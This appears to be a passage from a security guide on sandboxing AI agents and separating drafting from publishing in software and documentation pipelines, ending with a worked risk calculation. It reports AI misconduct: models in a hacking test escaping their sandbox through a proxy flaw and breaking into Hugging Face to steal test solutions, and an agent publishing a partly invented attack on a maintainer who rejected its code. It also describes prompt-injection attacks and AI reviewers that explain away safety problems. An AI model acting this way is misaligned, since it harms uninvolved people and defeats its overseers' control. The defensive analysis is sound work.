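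Goel also tested a simple version of this with the GPT-5.1 agent from his other experiments. The agent had a tool for running pipelines, and a pipeline script leaked secrets in all ten runs. After he added a policy check, no secrets leaked in ten further runs, and the agent still completed every task. The runs were also faster because the agent made fewer exploratory tool calls. He designed the check for this scenario, so the result does not show how well a similar check would catch an unanticipated script.

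An owner can find most amplified permissions by tracing what happens to the agent's files:

1. List every job that reads a file the agent can write.
2. For each job, find out whether it only copies the file or also executes something in it.
3. If it executes something, count that job's permissions as the agent's own.
4. Repeat the exercise for the files that this job writes.

Suppose an agent can write only to a documentation folder, but the folder also contains page templates. The job that builds the site executes those templates and holds the token for uploading the finished site, so the agent can publish without a publishing tool. Moving the templates to another folder would prevent this, as would building the site in a job without credentials and uploading it in a separate job that only copies the finished pages. The fourth step would have uncovered the shared cache at Cline if someone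 had counted the cache as a file.

### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

An agent that builds and tests software has to run code that nobody has reviewed. *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, by Podala Narasimha (2026), offers a useful standard for the agent's sandbox, which is that every restriction should hold even if an attacker controls everything the agent does. The paper concerns agents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, but the standard works equally well for a single build server.

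Sandboxes differ mainly in how they protect the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and devices. Programs use system calls to access these through the kernel. All the containers on a machine share the same kernel, so a single flaw in it may let a program escape its container.

gVisor, an open-source project begun at Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the real one. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program and answers most system calls itself, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to reach the real kernel. Kata Containers instead runs each workload in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel.

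| Sandbox | What separates the agent from the machine | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The machine's own kernel, which hides other programs and files | Very little; almost all software works |
| gVisor | A second kernel that handles most system calls | Slower for programs that make many system calls; some software fails |
| Small virtual machine | A separate kernel and the processor's own support for virtual machines | More memory, a slower start, and a host that supports virtual machines |

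gVisor's overhead matters here because software builds often open thousands of small files, and each one needs several system calls. An owner can measure the effect by running the project's build with and without gVisor. Podala Narasimha gives no figures for speed or attack success rates, so the paper's support for this ranking comes from how the three designs work, not from experiment.

The right choice also depends on what else runs on the machine. GitHub runs each job it hosts in a new virtual machine, so a container there already sits inside a stronger boundary, and an agent that escaped the container could reach only the rest of its own job. On a self-hosted server, several jobs may share one kernel, possibly including the release job, so an agent that runs code from strangers' pull requests should run in a small virtual machine. gVisor is a reasonable compromise if the server cannot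 run one.

### One environment per run

Even a strongly isolated sandbox offers little protection if files carry over from one job to the next. An agent might leave an altered tool or a planted instruction in its working folder, and a later run with different permissions would pick it up. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends creating a new sandbox for each session and deleting it afterwards. Sandboxes take time to start, so the Agent Sandbox project for Kubernetes can keep a pool of them ready.

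GitHub's hosted machines automatically clear their files after each job. On a self-hosted machine, files normally remain unless the owner configures it to reset after each job. The owner should also check whether the agent program keeps a memory between sessions, because deleting the sandbox gives little protection if the agent has saved a planted instruction in a database outside it.

Most of the sandbox's files can be read-only. Podala Narasimha gives an example configuration in which the system files are read-only, the program runs without administrator rights, and the sandbox has no credential for managing the cluster. The sandbox can use one processor, a gigabyte of memory and half a gigabyte of temporary storage. These limits stop a runaway test from exhausting the server, though many builds would need more. The agent needs write access to its copy of the source code, but the owner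 can make the workflow files in that copy read-only.

Only the proposed change and the test results should leave the sandbox after the run. The release job should rebuild the program from source code that a maintainer has accepted. It should not reuse the agent's compiled program, its downloaded packages or, as Cline's case showed, its cache. Rebuilding makes releases slower, but without it a reviewer could approve harmless source code while the pipeline published a program built from something else.

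### Which outside addresses the agent can contact

Egress control limits the outside addresses a program may contact. It protects against downloading malicious programs and sending out stolen data. The safest setting is no outside connection, which Podala Narasimha recommends for sandboxes that only run generated code. For the agent itself, the paper gives an example network that allows only DNS, the gateway to the agent's tools, and one address for the model.

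The owner should list approved services by domain name, such as the registry's, because large services often change their IP addresses. Even a short list controls only which services the agent contacts, not what it does there. If the list includes a site where anyone can upload files, the agent could send the owner's data to an attacker's account on that site.

Software builds make it hard to keep the list of allowed network destinations short, because they download packages from public registries. One solution is to have an ordinary step install the packages named in the accepted source code, then close the outside connection before the agent starts. The agent cannot add a new package, which many maintainers would consider an advantage because new dependencies deserve a person's attention anyway.

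### GitHub's agent container

GitHub's Agentic Workflows combine several of these measures. The agent runs in its own container, on a private network whose only exit is through a firewall. According to GitHub, the firewall sends web traffic through a proxy that checks each destination against a list of allowed domains. In strict mode, the tool that prepares workflows rejects any workflow that does not state its network settings. It also rejects wildcards, which would allow many related addresses at once.

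Owners can allow ready-made groups of domains, such as those for Python or JavaScript packages, or name their own. GitHub also uses this list to filter the text from users that the agent reads, such as issues, replacing links to unlisted sites with the word "redacted". Adding a domain so that a build can download from it therefore also lets outsiders show the agent links to that domain, which an owner could easily overlook.

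Access to files was harder to restrict, because many coding agents stop working in an ordinary container. GitHub describes "a fundamental trade-off between security and utility" for agents that have no access to secrets. A container with its own copy of every compiler and tool would have exposed less of the machine, but GitHub would have had to set up those tools again and allow downloads from more addresses through the firewall.

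GitHub instead lets the agent use the programs already on the machine. According to the documentation, some system folders are read-only, but the agent can read and write the home folder and the temporary files folder. This is looser than the read-only view described in the earlier GitHub blog post. Many tools save login details in the home folder, so an owner should not log in to a registry earlier in the same job than the agent starts, and should test which files the agent can see.

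The design also relies on trusted parts, including the kernel, the container software, and the three containers that run the firewall, the model proxy and the tool gateway. GitHub states that the separation holds even if an intruder takes over the agent's container completely, but a flaw in one of the trusted parts could undo it. The agent's container shares a kernel with the containers that hold the model key and the GitHub token, so an agent that exploited a kernel flaw might reach both, which is another reason to keep the token read-only.

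GitHub also excludes covert channels, which send information through something not meant to carry it, such as the timing of permitted requests. This omission is reasonable for a public documentation project, but a newsroom should keep the names of confidential sources out of the sandbox.

### How far to trust a sandbox

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test the hacking ability of several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and the models had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's statement on the incident (2026), the network allowed them only to install packages through an internal proxy that kept copies of packages from public registries.

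The models found a previously unknown flaw in that proxy and eventually used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they inferred that it might hold the test solutions, and took solutions from its production database. OpenAI later found that they had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials over a weekend. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and verified that its published software was clean. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, and changed its alerts so that serious ones now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

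Like AISI's test of Mythos 5, this was a hacking exercise, and OpenAI had also let the models use a large amount of computing power, so an agent fixing a broken build is much less likely to attack its sandbox. But the permitted connection was an ordinary package proxy, of the kind a careful owner might well install to avoid giving an agent open internet access. Such a proxy is still a good idea, as long as the owner updates it promptly and does not put it on a network that leads to the release machines.

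CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, like OpenAI, disclosed cases that summer in which models left their test environments and hacked real organisations. The Anthropic cases described earlier did not involve a technical escape, because somebody had left the environment connected to the internet by mistake. For most owners, such a mistake is a more likely danger than an unknown flaw in gVisor.

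The newest models are much better at this kind of attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of their target without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, never succeeded. AISI had again switched off the safeguards that customers' models have.

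The network was also easier to attack than its design suggests. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the reservations in AISI's technical report. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, one of Windows' security features was off, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and used no cloud services. It was a company network, not a sandbox, so the tests do not measure how often a model would escape from a container or a small virtual machine. But they make it unwise to assume that a well-configured network will stop an agent that has already escaped.

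Time limits offer some protection. Zorz reports that the median run took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. GitHub stops any job on its own machines after six hours, and the owner of an agent that labels issues could set the limit at ten minutes. Escaping from one container may take far less time than taking over a network, and newer models will probably be faster. But the limit is free, and when every run also starts in a new environment, it prevents an agent from continuing where it left off.

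A sandbox can also reveal more than its owner expects. In April 2026, AISI described putting an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who its human operator was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research there. File names, user names and logs can reveal a lot even if the agent never escapes, so the owner should remove them along with the credentials.

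Someone also has to monitor the sandbox. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. OpenAI has since promised to isolate its sandboxes, restrict internet access and use more computing power to monitor the models' written reasoning, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

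In October, three US agencies issued voluntary guidance for companies that test advanced models. According to CyberScoop, they recommend monitoring tools outside the sandbox and warn against relying only on other AI systems for monitoring. A small project that cannot employ a security team can still have its firewall record every blocked connection. An agent that labels issues has no reason to contact an unlisted address, so even one blocked attempt is worth investigating, and the pipeline can stop the job until a maintainer has looked at it.

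## Separating drafting from publishing

An agent that cannot read credentials or use a command line can still do harm if one of its tools publishes what it writes. It could publish a false or abusive page through the normal process, and the page may harm someone who has nothing to do with the pipeline.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project had been receiving a lot of poor code written with AI, so it required a person who understood the change to vouch for any new code. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun opened a pull request meant to make the library faster, and Shambaugh closed it under this rule.

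According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then researched his contributions and personal information and wrote an article, with some invented details, accusing him of prejudice and fear of competition. It published the article on its own public website. The agent linked to the article in a comment on the pull request, writing "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

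The agent's owner later came forward anonymously. The agent was an OpenClaw program running in a sandboxed virtual machine, with its own accounts so that it could not leak the owner's personal data. These precautions were sensible but protected only the owner. The owner had told the agent to blog frequently about its work, because reading a website was more convenient than receiving messages. A private page would have been just as convenient. The owner says they did not read the article before it appeared, and that when the agent reported comments on its pull requests, they usually told it to respond without asking.

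This agent had a command line and used it to publish, but it needed only two fixed operations, "save post" and "publish post".

Shambaugh thinks it 75% likely that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, 20% likely that the owner ordered or approved it, and 5% likely that a person was posing as an agent. The activity record fits the first explanation, since the article appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work. If the agent did act alone, requiring the owner's approval before publication could have stopped the article, but only if the owner had read it. Approval would not have stopped an attack the owner wanted.

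### How GitHub holds an agent's changes

GitHub's Agentic Workflows use staged writes, in which the agent proposes a change and a separate component checks it before it takes effect. GitHub calls this feature safe outputs. Suppose an agent corrects a project's documentation every night and may open at most three pull requests per run. GitHub's account of the design and GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describe roughly this sequence:

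1. The agent reads the repository with a read-only token and edits its own copy of the files.
2. It calls a tool named "create pull request". The tool checks the form of the request, adds it to a file and reports success, although nothing on GitHub has changed.
3. The agent exits, and its job uploads the file.
4. A second job uses an AI model to look for security threats, such as signs of planted instructions. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that this check is on by default.
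5. A third job, which has permission to write, checks that the owner allowed this type of change and counts the requests.
6. The same job removes unwanted content, such as credentials and links to unlisted sites, and checks that each request is for a permitted repository.
7. It creates the pull requests.

If the agent has asked for four pull requests, the specification requires the job to reject all four instead of accepting the first three. This is sensible because an unexpected number is a sign that something has gone wrong with the whole run. The agent has already exited, so it cannot respond to a refusal by trying another route.

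According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, an agent can by default open only one pull request per run, changing at most 100 files. Each pull request starts as a draft, and the agent cannot override this. The system also refuses changes to package lists, workflow files and agents' instruction files.

Two defaults may surprise the owner of a documentation agent. The README is a protected file because agents often read it as part of their instructions, but the owner can have the system open an issue for human review whenever the agent tries to change it. The agent's pull requests also do not start the project's automated tests, so a maintainer may review an untested change unless the owner arranges for the tests to run.

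A comment is public as soon as the third job writes it, whereas a pull request remains a proposal until somebody merges it. GitHub's specification acknowledges that an agent may produce plausible but unsuitable content while staying within its limits. For example, a single comment attacking a maintainer, with no links, would meet the limits on type, number and format. The AI check might flag it, but that check is meant to find security threats, not unfairness. An owner who is worried about what the agent might tell strangers should not let it post comments. For a new workflow, the owner can also use a preview mode that shows the agent's output without posting it.

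### The same separation in other systems

Most publishing systems can separate the right to propose a change from the right to make it public.

| System | What the agent can do | What makes the change public | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress | Submit drafts as a Contributor | An Editor publishes the draft | The agent can edit the draft while it waits |
| Protected branch | Open a pull request | Reviewers approve it and someone merges it | Administrators may be able to bypass the rule |
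| Deployment environment | Prepare a change for release | A named person approves the waiting job | The job may have other secrets from the start |
| npm | Prepare a version that the release job submits for review | A maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity | Older tokens may still publish directly |

GitHub applies extra rules to a protected branch, such as a minimum number of approvals before a merge. A deployment environment in GitHub is a destination, such as the live site, with its own rules and secrets. A job that uses the environment receives its secrets only after a listed reviewer approves the job, so an intruder who takes over the job before approval cannot read them. The owner should keep the live site's credential in the environment and can also tie trusted publishing to it.

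Someone other than the person who assigned the agent's task should approve its work. If someone asks Copilot, GitHub's own agent, to create a pull request, GitHub does not count that person's approval towards the required number. Otherwise, one person could ask an agent for a change and approve it themselves without a colleague seeing it.

A sole maintainer has no colleague to approve releases, but can still require a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key, before each one. This check also helps larger teams, since two stolen tokens were enough to start and approve LiteLLM's October release.

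### Approving the exact version

An approval should apply only to the version that the approver has seen. On WordPress, an agent with the Contributor role can edit its own draft until somebody publishes it. If the agent changes the draft after an editor has read it, the editor may publish text that nobody has read. To prevent this, editors can reassign the post to themselves before reading it, because Contributors cannot edit other people's posts. They can restore the original byline after publication, because Contributors cannot edit published posts.

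A pull request has the same weakness if an agent can add changes after a maintainer approves it. GitHub has a setting that cancels approvals when new changes arrive, and the owner of a protected branch should make sure it is on.

Software users install a file built from the source code, so the approval should cover that file. The pipeline can build the file from the accepted source and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. It then shows the hash to the approver and publishes only a file with the same hash. It should not rebuild the file after approval, because the second build could pick up something different. A label such as "release candidate" cannot replace the hash, because somebody can move the label to another file.

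A web page that loads images or scripts from another site can change after approval, because whoever controls that site can replace them at any time. The pipeline should therefore copy images onto the owner's site and reject scripts hosted elsewhere.

### What a high approval rate shows

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission prompts, which are requests to run a command or change a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Such rates don't prove that users ignore the prompts, although people often cite them as proof. If 93 of every 100 requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 93%. What users do when a request is dangerous matters more than the overall approval rate.

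Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each coding session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is better evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many requests, than the overall approval rate is.

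The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, but they knew somebody was assessing them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful. Anthropic also used the result to promote auto mode, in which a classifier makes these decisions. Still, the catch rate was so low that such prompts would be a poor safeguard even if the result was moderately biased. A second reviewer of the same kind would help only a little. If each independently catches 13.6% of dangerous requests, together they catch about 25%.

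We can infer much less from the experiment about an editor reading a finished article. Claude Code's users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presented for approval. They may have rejected many of those plans for being unhelpful, not unsafe, so the 39% doesn't measure how much danger they caught. But the gap between the two rates suggests that people pay more attention to a whole proposal than to one command in the middle of a task.

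### Fewer decisions and clearer changes

An agent might open, search and edit dozens of files while preparing one documentation update. If it works in a sandbox and can only save drafts, none of these actions needs a person's approval. Someone can decide once, when the update is ready, whether to publish it.

Parkinson and colleagues point out that requiring approval for every extension of narrow permissions shifts the burden to users, who are likely to grant broad permissions so they can get on with their work. The owner should therefore set routine permissions in advance and grant temporary extra permissions only in rare cases.

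Few people will carefully read a pull request that changes 100 files, so the owner of a small documentation site might limit an agent to five files per pull request. GitHub can close an agent's pull requests automatically after a set period, such as 14 days. This prevents a backlog that a maintainer might clear by approving everything at once.

A word-by-word comparison shows reviewers what has changed more clearly than the line-by-line comparison programmers usually use. In prose, a line may be a whole paragraph, so a changed digit is easy to miss. The reviewer should also see the finished page, along with a list of new links, altered commands, changed numbers and names of people. A conventional script can produce most of this list. The agent's own summary cannot replace the comparison, page and list, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may describe a change it did not make.

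The amount of review should depend on what could go wrong:

| Change | Review before publication |
|---|---|
| Spelling on an existing page | Fixed checks only, with a person reading a sample each week |
| New explanation in the documentation | One editor |
| Installation command or download link | Someone who tries it |
| Claim about a named person | An editor who checks the sources |
| New version of a package | A maintainer with a second proof of identity |

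The fixed checks for spelling corrections could require that an edit changes only a few letters, none of them in a link, name or code sample.

A file's type is a poor guide to how much harm a change to it could do. GitHub (2026) offers two levels of effort for its AI code reviews and lists documentation updates among the changes that may need only focused feedback. That is reasonable for most documentation, but a new download address on an installation page could send every new user to an attacker's program. The script that lists changed links and commands can also flag such pages for closer review.

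### Whether a second AI can approve

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the testers caught only six of the ones it missed. A person who clicks through prompts therefore adds almost nothing to a good automated check, and their time is better spent reading the finished work.

The classifier did less well on 52 real cases of overreach, missing 17% of them, according to figures Anthropic published in March. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. This could easily happen in a publishing pipeline, where an AI reviewer might take "get the release ready" as permission to publish it. The pipeline can avoid this by accepting approval only through a separate action, such as the maintainer signing in and clicking a button.

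Checking articles for planted instructions is also harder than checking commands. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read, so an outsider's text has little opportunity to influence the classifier directly. But an AI that reviews an article has to read it, and the article may contain a planted instruction that the agent that wrote it copied from a source.

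GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that lets Copilot's approval count toward those a repository requires. Administrators can restrict the setting to particular folders, and the approval lapses when somebody adds new changes. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. Together, these features appear to allow Copilot to write a change and then approve it. If a repository requires one approval and merges automatically, the change could reach the main version without anybody reading it.

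In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. If the same model writes and reviews, the reviewer may miss mistakes it would have made itself. By default, GitHub's threat detection uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks. That matters less for a security check than for a judgment of quality, but an instruction that fools one copy of a model may also fool another. Owners should use a different model for review where they can, although two models may still make some of the same mistakes.

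Adding more AI reviewers may not help if none of them is responsible for the whole result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping costs down, and could not fully achieve both goals. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6.

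The researchers tried assigning a reviewer to each programmer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everyone. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Agents in teams were less likely to check the safety of the complete system, and more likely to ignore or explain away the problems they found. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and give one agent responsibility for the whole system and the authority to change any part of it.

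These experiments used only Anthropic's models and forced a choice between safety and cost, so they don't show how often a team of AI editors would approve a bad article. But the same weakness could easily arise in a newsroom where one agent checks style, another checks links and a third checks dates. Each might be right to approve what it checked, even if the article unfairly accuses someone. One reviewer should be responsible for the whole article, work from a written standard and have the authority to stop publication.

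For most pipelines, an AI reviewer should be able to block changes but approve only those that are easy to reverse and confined to a few folders. Wrongly blocking a change usually causes a delay. A person should approve packages, installation instructions and claims about people. Despite its classifier's results, Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

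### Gradual release and rollback

Some faults appear only after publication. In a gradual release, the pipeline shows a new version to a small share of users and checks for errors before extending it to more. A busy web service might start with 1% of its visitors. At 1%, a documentation site with 500 visitors a day would reach only five people, so asking a few colleagues to use the new version for a day would probably be more informative. Pipelines also can't detect a false article by counting errors.

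On npm, a maintainer can publish a version under a label such as "next" before making it the default. This limits the damage from an agent's mistake, but someone who steals a token with direct publishing rights can skip this step. Some package managers also let users refuse versions newer than a set age, such as one day, which works no matter who published them. A one-day delay would have protected users from the unauthorised releases of Cline and LiteLLM, since outsiders spotted both in under half an hour.

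Rollback means restoring an earlier version. WordPress keeps earlier revisions of a post, and a software team can keep the last approved build ready to deploy. Restoring an old build does not restore the data that the new one changed, so the team also needs a data backup.

Rollback is a form of publishing, so an agent that can restore any version could bring back a dangerous command that somebody had already corrected. If an agent needs to act quickly at night, the owner can give it a single operation that restores the last approved version and blocks further releases until a person has reviewed what happened.

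Even a quick rollback does not remove copies that search engines and archives may have saved, and publishers cannot recall a newsletter from subscribers' inboxes. Delaying the newsletter for a few hours after the article appears gives site readers a chance to report mistakes first.

Removing a package from a registry prevents new installations, but the package stays on computers that already have it. Users may also have to replace stolen credentials, as in the LiteLLM attack.

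Damage to a reputation can be even harder to repair. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its article. The agent published an apology but left the original article online. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew its story with a brief statement, and Shambaugh reports that some readers took this to mean the attack had not happened as he described. A correction should therefore identify exactly what was wrong and appear at the article's original address, so that people who follow old links will see it.

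## A documentation site worked through with numbers

Suppose a small company publishes its software manual as a website. The pages are text files in a public GitHub repository, and a site generator turns them into web pages. Readers who find a mistake open an issue in the repository, and an agent reads each issue and proposes a correction. The agent runs 40 times a day, once per issue.

The company is invented, but a real team runs something similar. The ten developers of Aspire, a set of tools for distributed applications, use an agent that looks at every accepted code change and drafts documentation where the change needs it (GitHub, 2026). In 30 days the agent ran 396 times and produced 82 drafts, all of which the team merged. Aspire's agent starts from changes the team has already accepted, whereas anyone can write to the invented company's agent.

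### Who may do what at each stage

| Stage | Who acts | May read | May write | Credential and its life | Does code run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read comments | Fixed script | One comment and the page it concerns | One file for the agent | Read-only job token, until the job ends | Only the script |
| Draft: write the text | Agent | That file and the style guide | One file with the new text | None; a proxy adds the model key | No |
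| Draft: submit it | Fixed script | The agent's file | One draft pull request | Job token with write access, until the job ends | Only the script |
| Build preview | Site generator | The proposed pages and the templates | Preview pages in a sandbox | None | Yes |
| Review | Documentation editor | The comparison and the preview | An approval or a refusal | The editor's own login and a second proof of identity, for one session | No |
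| Publish | Fixed release job | The approved pages | The live site | Upload token, 15 minutes | Only a script that copies files |

The agent receives one file and returns another. If a planted instruction takes over a run, the worst result is a bad correction.

The script that submits the correction should accept changes only to the folder of manual pages. GitHub has a setting that rejects a whole proposal if any file in it is missing from the owner's list. This setting matters because a "documentation agent" may change other files. Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026), in *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, examined 1,478 pull requests that agents had made for documentation work and found that 29.0% changed no documentation file, compared with 16.6% for people. Some of these pull requests were probably mislabelled, which is another reason for an owner not to rely on the label.

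According to GitHub, a job token works for one repository and lasts at most six hours on GitHub's own machines. It can last up to 24 hours on a company's own server. The submitting script's token could write to other branches of the repository, so the company also has to protect the main branch.

The preview is the only stage where a stranger's comment might run as code. Mintlify (2025), which hosts documentation for other companies, disclosed that researchers had run code on its servers by placing it in a documentation page. The page used MDX, a format that mixes text with small pieces of code. NVD's *CVE-2025-67843 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, identifies those pieces as the attack route. Mintlify fixed the flaw the same day but also had to replace internal credentials. The invented company therefore writes its manual in a format without program code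 and builds previews in a sandbox with no credentials or outside connection.

### The assumptions

Every input to the calculations is an assumption:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Runs | 40 a day, or 14,600 a year |
| Runs that act on a planted instruction | 1 in 10,000, independently of one another |
| Runs that end in a proposed correction | All |
| Planted changes that the editor catches | 80% |
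| Time for one review | 3 minutes |
| Corrections plain and short enough for automatic checks | 30 out of 40 |
| Life of the upload token | 15 minutes, against 90 days for a stored one |

Nobody has measured the second figure for a site like this. It is the share of comments that carry an attack multiplied by the share of attacks that work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how often attacks work. It reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. If 0.5% of attacks work, a rate of 1 in 10,000 runs means that one comment in 50 carries an attack, or about 290 a year. If 8.5% work, one in 850 does, or about 17 a year.

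Seventeen a year seems plausible for a public manual, and 290 seems high unless somebody is targeting the company. The competitors also had advantages that a stranger would lack, such as seeing the agent's conversation beforehand, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound. Newer models may resist attacks better. The assumed rate could easily be ten times too high or too low.

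The 80% catch rate is a guess for an attentive editor who has a clear comparison of old and new text, and it is probably too high.

### With and without an editor

The expected number of runs a year that act on a planted instruction is 14,600 × 1/10,000 = 1.46. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^14,600 ≈ 77%

If the agent publishes directly, all of these changes reach the public. If an editor catches 80% of them first, 1.46 × 0.2 = 0.29 a year still reach the public, or about one every three and a half years. The chance of at least one in a given year falls to 25%.

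These figures are counts of events and don't measure how serious each one is. With the permissions in the table, an event is a bad page that somebody can restore. If the agent's job also had access to the upload token, the same 1.46 events could include the loss of the whole site.

### What the shorter token changes

A 90-day token lasts 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute one. Both lifetimes come from package registries, and a web host's may differ. PyPI issues 15-minute tokens for trusted publishing. Since October 2025, npm has limited new tokens with write access to 90 days, after previously allowing unlimited lifetimes, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). npm's default is seven days, which is 672 times as long as 15 minutes.

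The fraction describes one stolen copy. It doesn't mean that risk falls 8,640-fold, since seconds can be enough to do the damage, as at PocketOS. The company also issues a new token for every publication. If it publishes 40 corrections a day separately, and each token lasts its full 15 minutes without overlapping another, a valid token exists for ten hours a day. Publishing all the approved corrections in one daily batch would reduce that to 15 minutes, and few readers would mind waiting until the afternoon for a correction.

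### Two hours of reading a day

Reviewing 40 corrections a day at three minutes each takes two hours, or 730 hours a year, which is a lot for a small company. Suppose the company lets 30 of the 40 publish after automatic checks. A fixed script accepts a correction only if it changes no more than 200 characters on one existing page and touches no link, command, code sample, number or name. The rest go to the editor, who now spends 30 minutes a day reviewing ten corrections.

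If planted instructions are spread evenly over the runs, three-quarters of the 1.46 events, or about 1.1 a year, now skip review. The other 0.37 reach the editor, who misses 0.07. The total published is 1.17 a year, four times as many as when the editor read everything, and the chance of at least one is 69%, barely better than with direct publishing. However, the changes that skip review are short pieces of plain text, so only the 0.07 the editor misses, about one every 14 years, could include a malicious link or command.

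This result depends on the assumption of an even spread. An attacker who wants readers to download a malicious program needs a link or a command, and those always go to the editor. If every attacker wanted this, all 1.46 events would go to review and 0.29 would get through, as before. So the faster route increases the number of bad sentences, but it shouldn't increase the number of malicious links, provided the script works.

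### When that trade is sound

Deleting "not" from "do not disconnect the drive during the update" changes only three letters and passes every check listed so far, but the resulting instruction could be dangerous. The script should therefore also send the editor any correction that adds or removes a negative, and any change to a page about installation, security or deleting data. The remaining corrections are mostly to spelling, grammar and clumsy phrasing.

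Letting those corrections skip review saves about 550 hours a year and adds 0.88 published events, so the company saves roughly 625 hours for each extra event. That is a good trade if the event is a rude sentence that a reader reports and the editor removes in ten minutes. It would be a terrible one for an infusion pump manual, because one altered sentence could injure a patient before anybody reported it.

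Ordinary mistakes may be a bigger problem than attacks. The faster route publishes 10,950 corrections a year. If the agent gets 1% of them wrong with no outsider involved, readers see about 110 wrong corrections a year, against 1.1 planted ones. The company should have the editor read everything for the first month, including about 900 corrections of the kind that might later skip review. Even if all 900 were right, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 300, or about 36 mistakes a year. After that month, reading a tenth of the automatic corrections would take about an hour a week. This would reveal a common mistake fairly soon but would have only a one-in-ten chance of including any particular planted sentence.

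Before opening the faster route, the company should also check whether it needs one. The calculation assumes that every comment leads to a correction, but only 82 of GitHub's 396 Aspire runs produced a draft. At that rate, 40 runs would produce about eight drafts, and the editor could read them all in 25 minutes. Readers' comments may lead to corrections more often than code changes do, since most of Aspire's code changes had no effect on users. Still, many comments will be questions, thanks or complaints about the software. Aspire's first version drafted too much, and the team closed 9 of 69 pull requests before it tightened the instructions.

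The assumption that 30 of the 40 corrections would qualify is also uncertain. In the sample that Yamasaki and colleagues studied, 48.7% of agents' documentation pull requests changed only documentation files, but those agents had broader jobs than correcting a page. If 20 qualified, the editor would spend an hour a day on review, and 0.73 events a year would skip review.

### Tenfold changes in the two weakest assumptions

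The table varies the injection rate tenfold in either direction. In the worse case, the editor's catch rate falls tenfold, from 80% to 8%. It cannot rise tenfold, so the better case cuts the editor's misses tenfold, from 20% to 2%. Each cell gives the expected number of published events a year and, in brackets, the chance of at least one.

| Arrangement | 1 run in 100,000 | 1 run in 10,000 | 1 run in 1,000 |
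|---|---|---|---|
| Direct publishing | 0.15 (14%) | 1.46 (77%) | 14.6 (almost 100%) |
| Editor reads all, catches 8% | 0.13 (13%) | 1.34 (74%) | 13.4 (almost 100%) |
| Editor reads all, catches 80% | 0.03 (3%) | 0.29 (25%) | 2.9 (95%) |
| Editor reads all, catches 98% | 0.003 (0.3%) | 0.03 (3%) | 0.29 (25%) |
| Thirty skip review, editor catches 80% of the rest | 0.12 (11%) | 1.17 (69%) | 11.7 (almost 100%) |

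With an editor who catches 80%, the yearly chance ranges from 3% to 95% across the columns, so the 25% figure is not a reliable forecast. The fivefold reduction from that editor is the same in every column because it depends only on the catch rate.

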